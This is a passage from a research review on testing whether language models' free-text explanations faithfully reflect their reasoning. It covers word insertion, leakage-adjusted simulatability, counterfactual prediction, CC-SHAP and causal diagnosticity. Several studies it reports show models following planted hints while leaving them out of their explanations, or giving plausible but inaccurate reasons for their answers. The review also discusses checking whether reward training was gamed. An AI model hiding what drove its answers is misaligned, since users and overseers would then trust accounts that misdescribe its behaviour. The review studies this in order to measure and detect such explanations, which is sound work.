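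The search also counts mentions that make no sense, such as "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This is less of a problem than it seems, since an accurate report of a bad inference is still faithful. According to the explanation, the model treated "joyous" as evidence against "scrawny", which fits the change in its probabilities.

If the inserted word "joyous" influenced the answer but the explanation calls it irrelevant, the search wrongly counts the word as disclosed. Replacing the original test with a correlation does not help, because the correlation relies on the same search. To avoid this error, a judge would have to decide whether the explanation presents the word as a reason, which is harder than deciding whether it mentions the word.

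### Odd sentences

Random insertions face the same objection as deletions, since they can produce sentences that few people would write. In one Llama 2 example, the hypothesis "A person is in front of a brick wall" became "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall".

Researchers have responded by filtering more strictly. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% of insertions that Qwen 2.5 72B judged most natural, because many were still very unnatural when they kept the top 20%.

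Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had a GPT model write 20 coherent insertions for each of 1,000 items from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. They tested four instruction-tuned models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. When an insertion changed a model's answer, the explanation omitted the inserted word in 54.81% of cases on average, so omissions also occur when the insertions are coherent.

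Wang and Atanasova then tried to improve the explanations. They used the model's attention weights to find the five input words that mattered most for its answer, showed it these words, and had it revise its explanation over three rounds. The omission rate on the original test fell to 36.02%. This is weaker evidence of greater faithfulness than it appears, because a model that works a list of input words into its explanation will mention more inserted words, whether or not each of them mattered. Reporting how often the revised explanations mention words that had no effect would settle the question.

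Another difficulty is that an inserted word can make both statements in a ComVE question sensible, or neither. Siegel and colleagues reply that the test doesn't grade the answer, and that a model's reasons matter at least as much when a question is confusing. This is a good defense of the test's logic, but it doesn't show that models explain confusing questions as faithfully as clear ones.

### When the word works indirectly

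An inserted word might change the answer by making the model rely on other parts of the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the explanation should still point to the word, because inserting it changed the answer. They expect such cases to be rare, especially when researchers insert words instead of deleting them, but they did not test this.

An example from the 2025 study shows why the question is difficult. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, and its explanation was that the man could be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the grayish building", the probability of "entailment" rose to 93.8%, and the new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

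Siegel and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful because it doesn't indicate that "grayish" had such a large effect. But the explanation may be partly accurate. The color might have led the model to interpret the scene as the outside of the building, and the sweeping then supported its answer. In that case, the explanation gives a reason the model used but omits what led the model to use it. The test can show that an explanation left out a cause, but not that its stated reasons are false.

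The control experiment with images roughly shows how often an answer changes for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the edit. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, removing an object changed 9.4% of its answers, and processing the image without removing anything changed 3.6%. When it explained first, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. A similar control for text could replace a word with a close synonym and count how often the answer changes.

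The test can also miss words that matter. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, inserting an equally good reason will barely change the probabilities. An explanation that cites the new reason would then lower the model's correlational score, even if the model relied on that reason.

### Tasks where the model has nothing to hide

A high score on these datasets also doesn't show that a model has access to its own reasons. A good model asked whether running dogs are asleep probably relies on much the same words as a person would. If it has learned to write explanations that people find convincing, those explanations will mention the influential words anyway. Siegel and colleagues raise this objection themselves, warning that results on commonsense tasks could overestimate faithfulness where it matters most, such as when people would disapprove of a model's real reasons.

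They suggest using questions with several plausible ways to reach an answer, and inserting words that affect only some of them, to see whether a model reports the one it used. The control suggested earlier for edits would also help here. A different model could explain the first model's answers, to see whether the second model's explanations track the influential words equally well.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* tests models by inserting hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", as well as random words. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B often followed the hints without mentioning them. A person explaining an answer would also usually give a reason from the question instead of citing the teacher, so imitating good explanations does not teach a model to disclose the hint.

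### Training models to mention what changed their answers

The same researchers also used the test to train models. They recorded whether each insertion had changed the model's answer, then rewarded explanations that mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no effect. The training questions came from e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a dataset about social situations, and they also tested the models on ComVE and StrategyQA. In every set, half of the insertions were influential, so always or never mentioning the insertion would earn only half the reward.

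The phi score for random words rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. These scores are not comparable with those from the 2025 study, because the sets here were balanced and answer changes were rare in that study. For hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It gives the same two figures for an experiment in which the models learned only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer, so one pair may be an error.

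Models that had learned to make those predictions still did not use that knowledge in their explanations, and often wrote that the word had not affected their decision. Recognizing an influence and disclosing it therefore seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size.

The researchers checked whether the models were gaming the reward. Explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion, but did not copy more of the prompt. Learning to mention one kind of insertion transferred poorly to the other. After training on random words alone, Llama scored 0.178 on hints. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not help either model with random words.

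The researchers also identified the influential insertions only once, before training, which is a problem because a word that used to change a model's answer may stop doing so as the model changes. The reward still requires the explanation to mention that word. The researchers did not measure how much the models' answers had changed, and they note that some of the improvement could come from answers shifting to match the original records of which insertions were influential.

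## Predicting the model's answer from its explanation

Inserting a word tests only whether an explanation mentions that word. An explanation that describes how a model decides should also help readers predict the model's answers. Simulatability measures how much it helps. An observer, either a person or another model, predicts the model's answers with and without its explanations, and the score is the difference in accuracy. If the observer predicts 70% of the answers correctly from the questions alone and 85% with the explanations, the score is 15 percentage points.

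The observer predicts what the model answered, right or wrong. The score therefore needs no gold labels and no human explanations for comparison.

### Explanations that give the answer away

In the simplest version, the observer predicts the answer to the question that the explanation is about. This is a problem on e-SNLI because the explanations alone usually reveal the label. A classifier that Camburu and colleagues trained only on the human explanations found the correct label 96.83% of the time, and Wiegreffe and colleagues got 97.67% when they repeated the experiment with T5. On CoS-E, where their model also saw the answer options, it found the correct answer 84.84% of the time in the first version of the dataset and 68.63% in the second.

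Label leakage occurs when an explanation's wording reveals the answer without giving a reason for it. Suppose a model answers "neutral" and writes "Just because the dogs are running doesn't mean they are brown", although neither the premise nor the hypothesis mentions color. An observer who knows the e-SNLI templates will predict "neutral" from "Just because", so the explanation gets full credit because of a stock phrase.

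Leakage depends on wording as well as content. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" explains both why a woman in the park entails a person in the park and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". An annotator could also have explained the contradiction by writing that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there. This longer version relies on the same fact but, unlike the shorter one, reveals the label.

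### The leakage-adjusted score

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They trained T5 as the observer and randomly hid the question or the explanation during training, so that it could predict from either one alone or from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer finds the model's answer from the explanation alone. For each item, the effect of the explanation is

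effect = (1 if the observer is right with question and explanation, else 0) − (1 if it is right with the question alone, else 0)

The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) averages the effect separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the mean of the two averages:

LAS = ½ × (average effect for leaking explanations + average effect for non-leaking explanations)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 explanations.

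| | Items | Right from question alone | Right with explanation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 720 | 891 | +19 points |
| Not leaking | 100 | 70 | 60 | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 790 | 951 | +16.1 points |

Plain simulatability is 16.1 points, but LAS is (19 − 10) / 2 = 4.5. Most of the explanations reveal the answer, which makes them look helpful overall, but the rest mislead the observer.

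Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four kinds of T5 system. The systems used either one model for both answers and explanations or a separate model for each, and they wrote explanations either from the question alone or to support a particular answer. For the human explanations, the observer predicted the human label.

| Explanations | e-SNLI: observer's accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: observer's accuracy | CoS-E: LAS |
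|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| One model, from the question alone | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| One model, for its own answer | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Two models, from the question alone | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Two models, for each possible answer | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

The single model that explained its own answers shows why the correction matters. With its explanations, the observer predicted almost every e-SNLI answer, but the LAS was only 4.3, with a margin of error of about 4 points. On CoS-E, its LAS was close to zero. The system that wrote an explanation for each possible answer did about as well as people on both datasets. Its second model read the explanations before choosing an answer, so the answer could depend on them.

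LAS has weaknesses too. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label, so the remaining 3%, roughly 300 test items, determine half of the score. Because e-SNLI explanations nearly always point to some label, many of the "non-leaking" ones probably point to a label the model didn't choose. Hase and colleagues report that such explanations misled the observer and caused the −15.8.

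The score also can't distinguish a stock phrase from a good reason that implies the answer. "Dogs cannot run and sleep at the same time" reveals the label by giving a reason for it. This is why Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself.

To check the T5 observer, three of the researchers took its place for 600 items. They agreed with it more about which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53) than about which ones helped (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the human observer, and 104 made no difference. Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality had no clear relation to LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Asking people which explanations are good would therefore tend to reward leakage.

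### Do human explanations contain more than the answer?

Researchers have also asked whether human explanations help a model find the gold label. Since the explanations don't describe any model's decision, this tests the datasets, but it also shows what a model trained on them might learn to write. Yao and colleagues' comparison of T5 models also covered e-SNLI and ComVE and included models that saw explanations only at test time. The table gives the models' accuracy.

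| Dataset | No explanations | Only at test time | In training and at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% |

Human explanations improved accuracy on every dataset when models had trained with them, but without that training they greatly reduced accuracy on e-SNLI and ComVE. Yao and colleagues suspect that negations confused the models, since explanations of neutral pairs and nonsensical statements contain many of them. They propose adding the two changes in accuracy into one score, which for e-SNLI is 7.4 − 23.1 = −15.7 points. That sum obscures the table's most useful result, that models have to learn how to read these explanations. In e-SNLI, the easiest thing to learn is which template goes with which label, and the experiment has no control for leakage.

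Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, did try to remove the leak. When people saw only an explanation and the answer options, they picked the correct answer for 43% of CoS-E items and 78% of ECQA items. One of the researchers then sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by whether they leak the answer and whether they add background knowledge. For a question about a basketball with a hole in it, the explanation "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" adds knowledge without naming the answer, "full of air". For a question about where to find a cheap book, "discount shop retail shop" only gives away the answer.

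The researchers tested a T5 model trained without explanations and T5 models trained with explanations for 5% of the training questions. The test questions came with their CoS-E explanations.

| Type of explanation | Share of items | Trained without explanations | Trained with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no leak | 4.8% | 40.7% | 59.9% |
| Knowledge and leak | 6.7% | 46.3% | 87.4% |
| Leak only | 44.8% | 46.8% | 89.0% |
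| Neither | 43.7% | 46.0% | 54.7% |

Explanations that leaked the answer helped about equally whether or not they added knowledge. Sun and colleagues emphasize the 47.22% gain from explanations that added knowledge without leaking the answer. That is a relative gain, from 40.7% to 59.9% accuracy on only 59 questions, or about 11 more correct answers.

The baseline is also too low, because seeing explanations reduced the untrained model's accuracy on all questions from 57.0% to 46.1%. Some of the improvement after training must come from reversing this drop, which would explain why even explanations with neither knowledge nor a leak seem to add almost nine points.

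The sentence order in ECQA's explanations also reveals the answer. The explanations always discuss the correct option first, and a model can learn to use this pattern. A T5 model trained on all of them predicted the answer correctly 97.8% of the time when the test explanations kept their original sentence order, but only 76.3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

The clearest evidence that knowledge helps even when it doesn't give away the answer comes from QuaRTz, a set of questions about how quantities relate. Its questions come with general statements. For a question comparing a box of bricks with a box of feathers, the statement is that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. T5 got 70.9% right without the statements and 81.5% when it had them throughout training and testing. It gained hardly anything when up to 30% of the training questions had statements.

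Explanations that people rate more highly also don't necessarily help a classifier more. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) had two versions of GPT-2 write ECQA explanations. Raters found valid reasoning in 28.5% of one version's explanations and 10.7% of the other's, but BERT classifiers trained with them were 46.0% and 46.8% accurate, respectively.

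### Are the answer and the explanation linked inside the model?

An observer sees only text, but Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for signs that a model produces its answer and its explanation by related processes. They used a T5 model that writes the answer and then the explanation, and ran two tests on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

One test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If either the answer or the explanation breaks down at a noise level where the other is still fine, the two are probably only weakly related. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept answering "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to a noise level of 15. At 20, both became nonsense. On all three datasets, answers and explanations broke down at about the same noise level.

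The other test uses gradients to find the words that matter most for the answer, hides them, retrains the model, and checks whether its explanations get worse than they do after hiding random words. It then repeats this with the words that matter for the explanation, measuring the accuracy of the answers instead. Both times, hiding the important words lowered performance more than hiding random ones.

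The model passed, but Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is easy to pass because enough noise makes the input unreadable, and even a model that computed its answer and explanation separately would then fail at both. The word test is harder to pass by accident, but any competent explanation of why a sitting man isn't lying down needs "sits" and "laying", whatever the model used for its answer.

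Their measure of explanation quality was a version of simulatability in which the observer predicts the gold label instead of the model's answer, because the noisy models often produced no usable answer. Human explanations raised the observer's accuracy by 7.8 points on e-SNLI and about 20 on CoS-E. The T5 model's own explanations lowered it by 0.9 points on e-SNLI and about 6 on CoS-E. But a faithful explanation of a wrong answer would also lower this score.

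### Predicting answers to changed questions

If an explanation reveals the model's answer, that leak helps an observer much less when the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. In this test, called counterfactual simulatability, the observer can see the original answer and uses the explanation to predict how the model would treat a new case. The observer also interprets the explanation, unlike in tests that use it to build a new input.

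In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed a test of whether people can predict a model's answers to related questions from its free-text explanations. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

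GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Human annotators then decided what answer the explanation implied for each question, and skipped questions for which it implied none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model that wrote the explanation gave the implied answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It made little difference whether the model gave its explanation before or after the answer.

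Both models are long out of date, but two of the checks still matter. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect explanations that don't match a model's behavior. They also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. The raters agreed with each other fairly well (about 0.38), but their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02), so more convincing explanations did not make the model more predictable.

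Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations. On yes/no questions, a precision of 80% could come largely from the observer's own knowledge.

### People gained confidence but little accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison. They collected StrategyQA answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, with each model explaining both before and after its answer. They then changed the questions in seven ways. In three, one of these language models wrote a follow-up question. The other four were more controlled:

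- supposing that a condition in the question were different
- replacing a key term with a synonym or a broader term
- strengthening or weakening a word such as "all" or "some"
- adding supporting facts from the dataset.

One question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the model answers no. The changed question is whether they could if someone had altered the Oscars to match the pins' size, shape and weight.

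Two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, acted as observers. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 for GPT-4.1. Explanations written before the answer did about as well as those written after it, as in Chen and colleagues' results.

These gains are smaller than they look, because the observers could decline to guess and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong prediction. In one setting, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. Explanations raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, but mostly because it guessed more often, on 91.9% of questions instead of 76.8%. When it did guess, it was right 86.0% of the time without explanations and 88.1% with them. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, explanations would have raised its accuracy from about 77.6% to 85.0%, a gain of about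 7 points instead of 15.

The experiment with people avoids this problem because everyone had to guess yes or no. The 28 participants, all students, predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of 50 questions, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Accuracy, all questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
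| Accuracy, changed condition | 36% | 40% |
| Accuracy, added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Accuracy, follow-ups by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Explanations made people two points more accurate at predicting the model, and Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help. But this gain is based on 100 questions for each of the seven kinds of change, and it could be chance. Confidence rose much more clearly. When people become much more confident but hardly more accurate, the explanation they read was probably plausible but contained little information about the model.

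On questions with a changed condition, people did worse than a coin toss even with explanations, so GPT-4 often did the opposite of what they expected. The participants' notes suggest that the explanations didn't help because they justified the original answer and often did not mention the condition that had changed. In one case from the notes, an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to predict wrongly that the model would call police work dangerous.

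The language models were poor substitutes for people here. The weaker observer's yes/no predictions matched the participants' about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their annotators had the narrower task of judging what an explanation implied.

### Explanations from a different model

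An observer may learn from an explanation how to answer the question rather than how the model answers it. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in a follow-up study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by showing the observer one model's explanation and asking it to predict another model's answers.

They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. The observer, GPT-5 mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other. The models were versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

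| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The researchers found the influential text with a separate method that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. When GPT-4o mini rewrote that text as a fluent sentence, the gain fell to about two points, so fluency did not make the explanations more useful.

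Reasoning written before the answer looks by far the best. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when used to predict Llama's own answers, but it also added 18.2 on average when used to predict other models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers. The remaining six points could reflect something specific to Llama, and Hong and Roth treat them that way.

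In one example, the changed question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning on the original question included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer with a date when it wasn't shown this reasoning, but correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when it was. The reasoning had nearly answered the new question already, so changing the question doesn't fully prevent leakage when both questions are about the same text.

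### When usefulness and faithfulness come apart

A faithful explanation may not help an observer predict the model's answer. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's weights, the numbers that determine everything it does. The weights describe its decisions perfectly, but no person can use them to predict an answer. A short explanation may not help if the observer already knew the answer, which is one reason the stronger observer in the StrategyQA experiment gained less than the weaker one. An explanation can also mislead an observer whose beliefs differ from the model's. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains that omnivores can use chopsticks and then says that pigs cannot, because it doesn't know that pigs are omnivores. The explanation may be accurate, but it leads an observer who knows that pigs are omnivores to the wrong prediction.

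An unfaithful explanation can also help an observer predict the model's answers, as with the model that relies on the word "sleeping" but explains that dogs cannot run and sleep at the same time. Someone who believes this will correctly predict "contradiction" when the premise instead describes dogs swimming or chasing a ball. The explanation reminds the observer how the task works, and the shortcut usually gives the correct answer.

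An observer can tell whether the model used its stated reason or a shortcut only from a question where the two lead to different answers, such as one about dogs curled up with their eyes closed. Follow-up questions that a language model writes, or that come from the same passage, will include such cases only by luck. The SNLI pairs with edited premises from Kaushik and colleagues are a better source, because a shortcut based on the hypothesis alone must fail on some of them. If an observer predicted the answers to those pairs better from the model's own explanations than from another model's, the explanations would contain information specific to that model.

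## Testing the tests where the model's reason is known

The scores from the tests so far are useful only if faithful explanations score higher than unfaithful ones. To check this, researchers need cases where they already know the model's reason, much as doctors check a new diagnostic test on patients whose illness they already know. The rationales in e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE don't provide such cases, because they record people's reasons, not the model's.

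### Looking inside the model

Parcalabescu and Frank think that most tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with each other. They add that a pass is always provisional, because the model may have been consistent only until someone tries the edit that would expose it. They compare such tests to a policeman questioning a suspect for hours, and would prefer something like a lie detector, which relies on signals a suspect can't easily suppress.

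Siegel and colleagues reply that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test. They cite Contrast Consistent Search, a method that used a model's internal activity to detect answers the model "knows" are untrue. Later work found that it often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. They suggest that a reliable measurement may need both kinds of test. That seems sensible, but it leaves open which test to believe when two disagree.

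Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that drive the answer with those that drive the explanation:

1. For the answer, estimate each input token's Shapley value. This is the average change in the answer's probability when the token joins different subsets of the other tokens. With p tokens there are 2^p subsets, so the researchers sample only 2p + 1 of them.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives each token a share between −1 and 1.
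3. Repeat this for every token of the explanation, and average each input token's shares.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares. It is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

In an invented example, a model answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" but explains its answer by saying that dogs cannot run and sleep at the same time.

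| Input word | Share in the answer | Average share in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| running | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| sleeping | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The similarity is 0.38 / (0.81 × 0.60), or about 0.78. This is fairly high for an unfaithful explanation, because both lists give "sleeping" a large share. CC-SHAP uses only the numbers, so it doesn't measure whether the explanation correctly describes what the word did. Faithful explanations can also score lower, since a model that writes a sentence about dogs has to draw on the word "dogs" even if that word played no part in the answer.

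Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's inner workings, not that it measures faithfulness. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per item. It needs no specially written inputs, but it hides parts of the input to estimate Shapley values, so the objection about strange text applies here too.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* uses activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. The paper's score is high if the answer and the explanation have the same internal causes. The method avoids unnatural inputs, but it is unclear how much the two sets of causes can differ before an explanation stops being faithful.

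### The same models on different tests

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 open models, with 100 items from each of five tasks, including e-SNLI and ComVE. Besides word insertion and input reconstruction, the eight tests include a planted hint and four tests of chain-of-thought that Tamera Lanham and colleagues designed in 2023:

- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short.
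- Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with dots.
- Adding Mistakes puts an error into the reasoning and lets the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning.

If the answer stays the same after any of the first three changes, the reasoning counts as unfaithful, because the answer didn't depend on it. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning the same, so the reasoning counts as unfaithful if the answer changes.

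The table shows results for six of the models on ComVE. Except for CC-SHAP, the figures are the percentage of explanations each test counted as faithful.

| Model | Word insertion | Input reconstruction | Filler Tokens | Paraphrasing | Planted hint | CC-SHAP (answer first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75 | 76 | 10 | 77 | 18 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 86 | 19 | 38 | 62 | 68 | −0.03 |
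| Mistral 7B chat | 75 | 48 | 27 | 70 | 57 | 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 22 | 95 | 16 | 81 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Falcon 40B chat | 22 | 46 | 52 | 61 | 42 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 | 35 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.00 |

Of the 11 models, the chat version of Llama 2 7B did best on word insertion, but it did much worse than Falcon 7B on input reconstruction, where Falcon scored 95%. The rank correlation between these two tests across the models is only about 0.2. GPT-2 almost never changed its answer when the researchers altered the input or the reasoning, so it gets 100% on tests that penalize a changed answer and 0% on tests that penalize an unchanged one.

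Parcalabescu and Frank treat this disagreement as evidence that the tests don't measure faithfulness. The disagreement does show that the tests can't all be measuring the same thing well. But some tests examine explanations written before the answer and others examine explanations written after it, and the two kinds could differ in faithfulness. Many of the models were also poor at the tasks. On e-SNLI, only Mistral's chat version got more than half the labels right, and five models did worse than guessing.

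Scores on the existing tests also varied considerably when the researchers repeated the ComVE tests three times on seven models, because the models wrote new explanations each time. CC-SHAP scores barely changed, though this doesn't show that they are correct.

Of the eight tests, word insertion agreed with CC-SHAP most often. Adding Mistakes came second, but it also disagreed with CC-SHAP most often. Chat models generally had higher CC-SHAP scores than their base versions, except in the Falcon family. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size, unlike the 2025 study of 75 models, but they tested only three sizes on 100 items per task and could easily have missed a modest trend.

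### Giving the model a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid comparing tests only with each other by creating cases in which they know the model's reason. Their method, causal diagnosticity, works like this:

1. Make two versions of a model. Give one the false fact that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer.
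2. Ask whether Rihanna is a singer. Both versions should answer "no", but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation for each version: "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "No, Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer".
4. Have a metric score both explanations for the "researcher" version. It should give the explanation that mentions "researcher" a higher score.

Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score, with each tie counting as half. If a metric gives the higher score to the faithful explanation in 600 of 1,000 pairs, to the unfaithful one in 300, and ties in 100, its diagnosticity is 0.65. Random scores would give 0.5.

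There are four tasks. In each, the two versions should give the same answer.

| Task | Example question | How the two reasons differ |
|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher, or a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to what? | Paris is France's capital, or just a city there |
| Object Counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | The apple and grape are fruit, or the dog and grape |
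| Multi-hop Reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has seven? | Baldwin has three, or four |

Analogy and Object Counting have 1,000 questions each. Multi-hop Reasoning has 200, adapted from StrategyQA.

In the main experiments, an "edit" is a sentence in the prompt that begins "New Fact". The researchers preferred this to changing the model's weights because weight editing needs facts in a rigid format and careful tuning for each model.

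The researchers checked whether each edit had worked by testing whether the model predicted the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on FactCheck, but it did less than half the time on Analogy, probably because the edits contradict well-known facts about capital cities. Zaman and Srivastava call the Analogy results unreliable, so the table leaves them out and gives the diagnosticity of each metric on the remaining data for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

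| Metric | FactCheck: Qwen | FactCheck: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Multi-hop: Qwen | Multi-hop: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.630 | 0.843 | 0.682 | 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.566 | 0.724 | 0.468 | 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 | 0.427 | 0.614 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.448 | 0.525 |
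| CC-SHAP, explanation first | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP, answer first | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.438 | 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.512 |

Filler Tokens was the only metric that did significantly better than chance on all four tasks with both models. Early Answering was second overall but fell below chance on Multi-hop Reasoning.

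Simulatability scores low because the test pairs explanations that support the same answer. An observer will usually predict "no" from either one, so both explanations get the same score.

Ties also lower the scores of metrics that record only whether the answer changed. With Qwen on FactCheck, the binary version of Filler Tokens scored 0.500, while the version that used the change in the answer's probability scored 0.828.

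### Why Filler Tokens did well

Filler Tokens takes the answer's probability with the explanation in place and subtracts its probability when dots replace the explanation. Zaman and Srivastava also tried a version in which one short run of dots replaces the whole explanation. The prompt with dots is then identical for both explanations in a pair, so the same number is subtracted from both, and the metric gives the higher score to whichever explanation makes the answer more probable. This would explain why stars, dashes or dollar signs worked about as well as dots.

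On FactCheck, the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher. The faithful explanation repeats this and the unfaithful one contradicts it, so the faithful one unsurprisingly makes the model more confident. The metric may therefore be detecting agreement with the prompt. Agreement is enough to identify the faithful explanation here, but it would be little help on e-SNLI, where faithful and unfaithful explanations can both agree with the two sentences.

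The result also depends heavily on the setup. This table gives the diagnosticity of Filler Tokens for versions of Qwen 2.5. The 32B and 72B models had further training to follow instructions.

| Setup | FactCheck | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, main experiment | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| 7B, facts edited into the weights | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | – |
| 7B, explanations by the model | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
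| 32B, main method | 0.692 | 0.358 | 0.942 | 0.500 |
| 72B, main method | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.903 | 0.678 |

Weight edits worked much less often than prompt edits on FactCheck, which may explain the drop there. But they worked better than prompt edits on Object Counting, and Filler Tokens still fell to chance there. When the model wrote its own explanations, they often omitted the edited fact on Analogy and Object Counting, so some pairs may not have contained a clearly faithful explanation. Paraphrasing did best on these model-written explanations.

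Changing the scoring rules also changed the ranking of the metrics. In the first version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as losses and scored Filler Tokens by how much the answer's probability changed in either direction. No metric consistently beat chance, and Paraphrasing was the most reliable. The final version counts ties as half and gives credit only when the probability falls. With Gemma on FactCheck, these changes raised the score of Filler Tokens from 0.280 to 0.893. The new rules make more sense, since an answer that becomes more likely without the explanation did not depend on it, but a ranking this sensitive to scoring rules is weak evidence for any one metric.

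### What the edits leave uncertain

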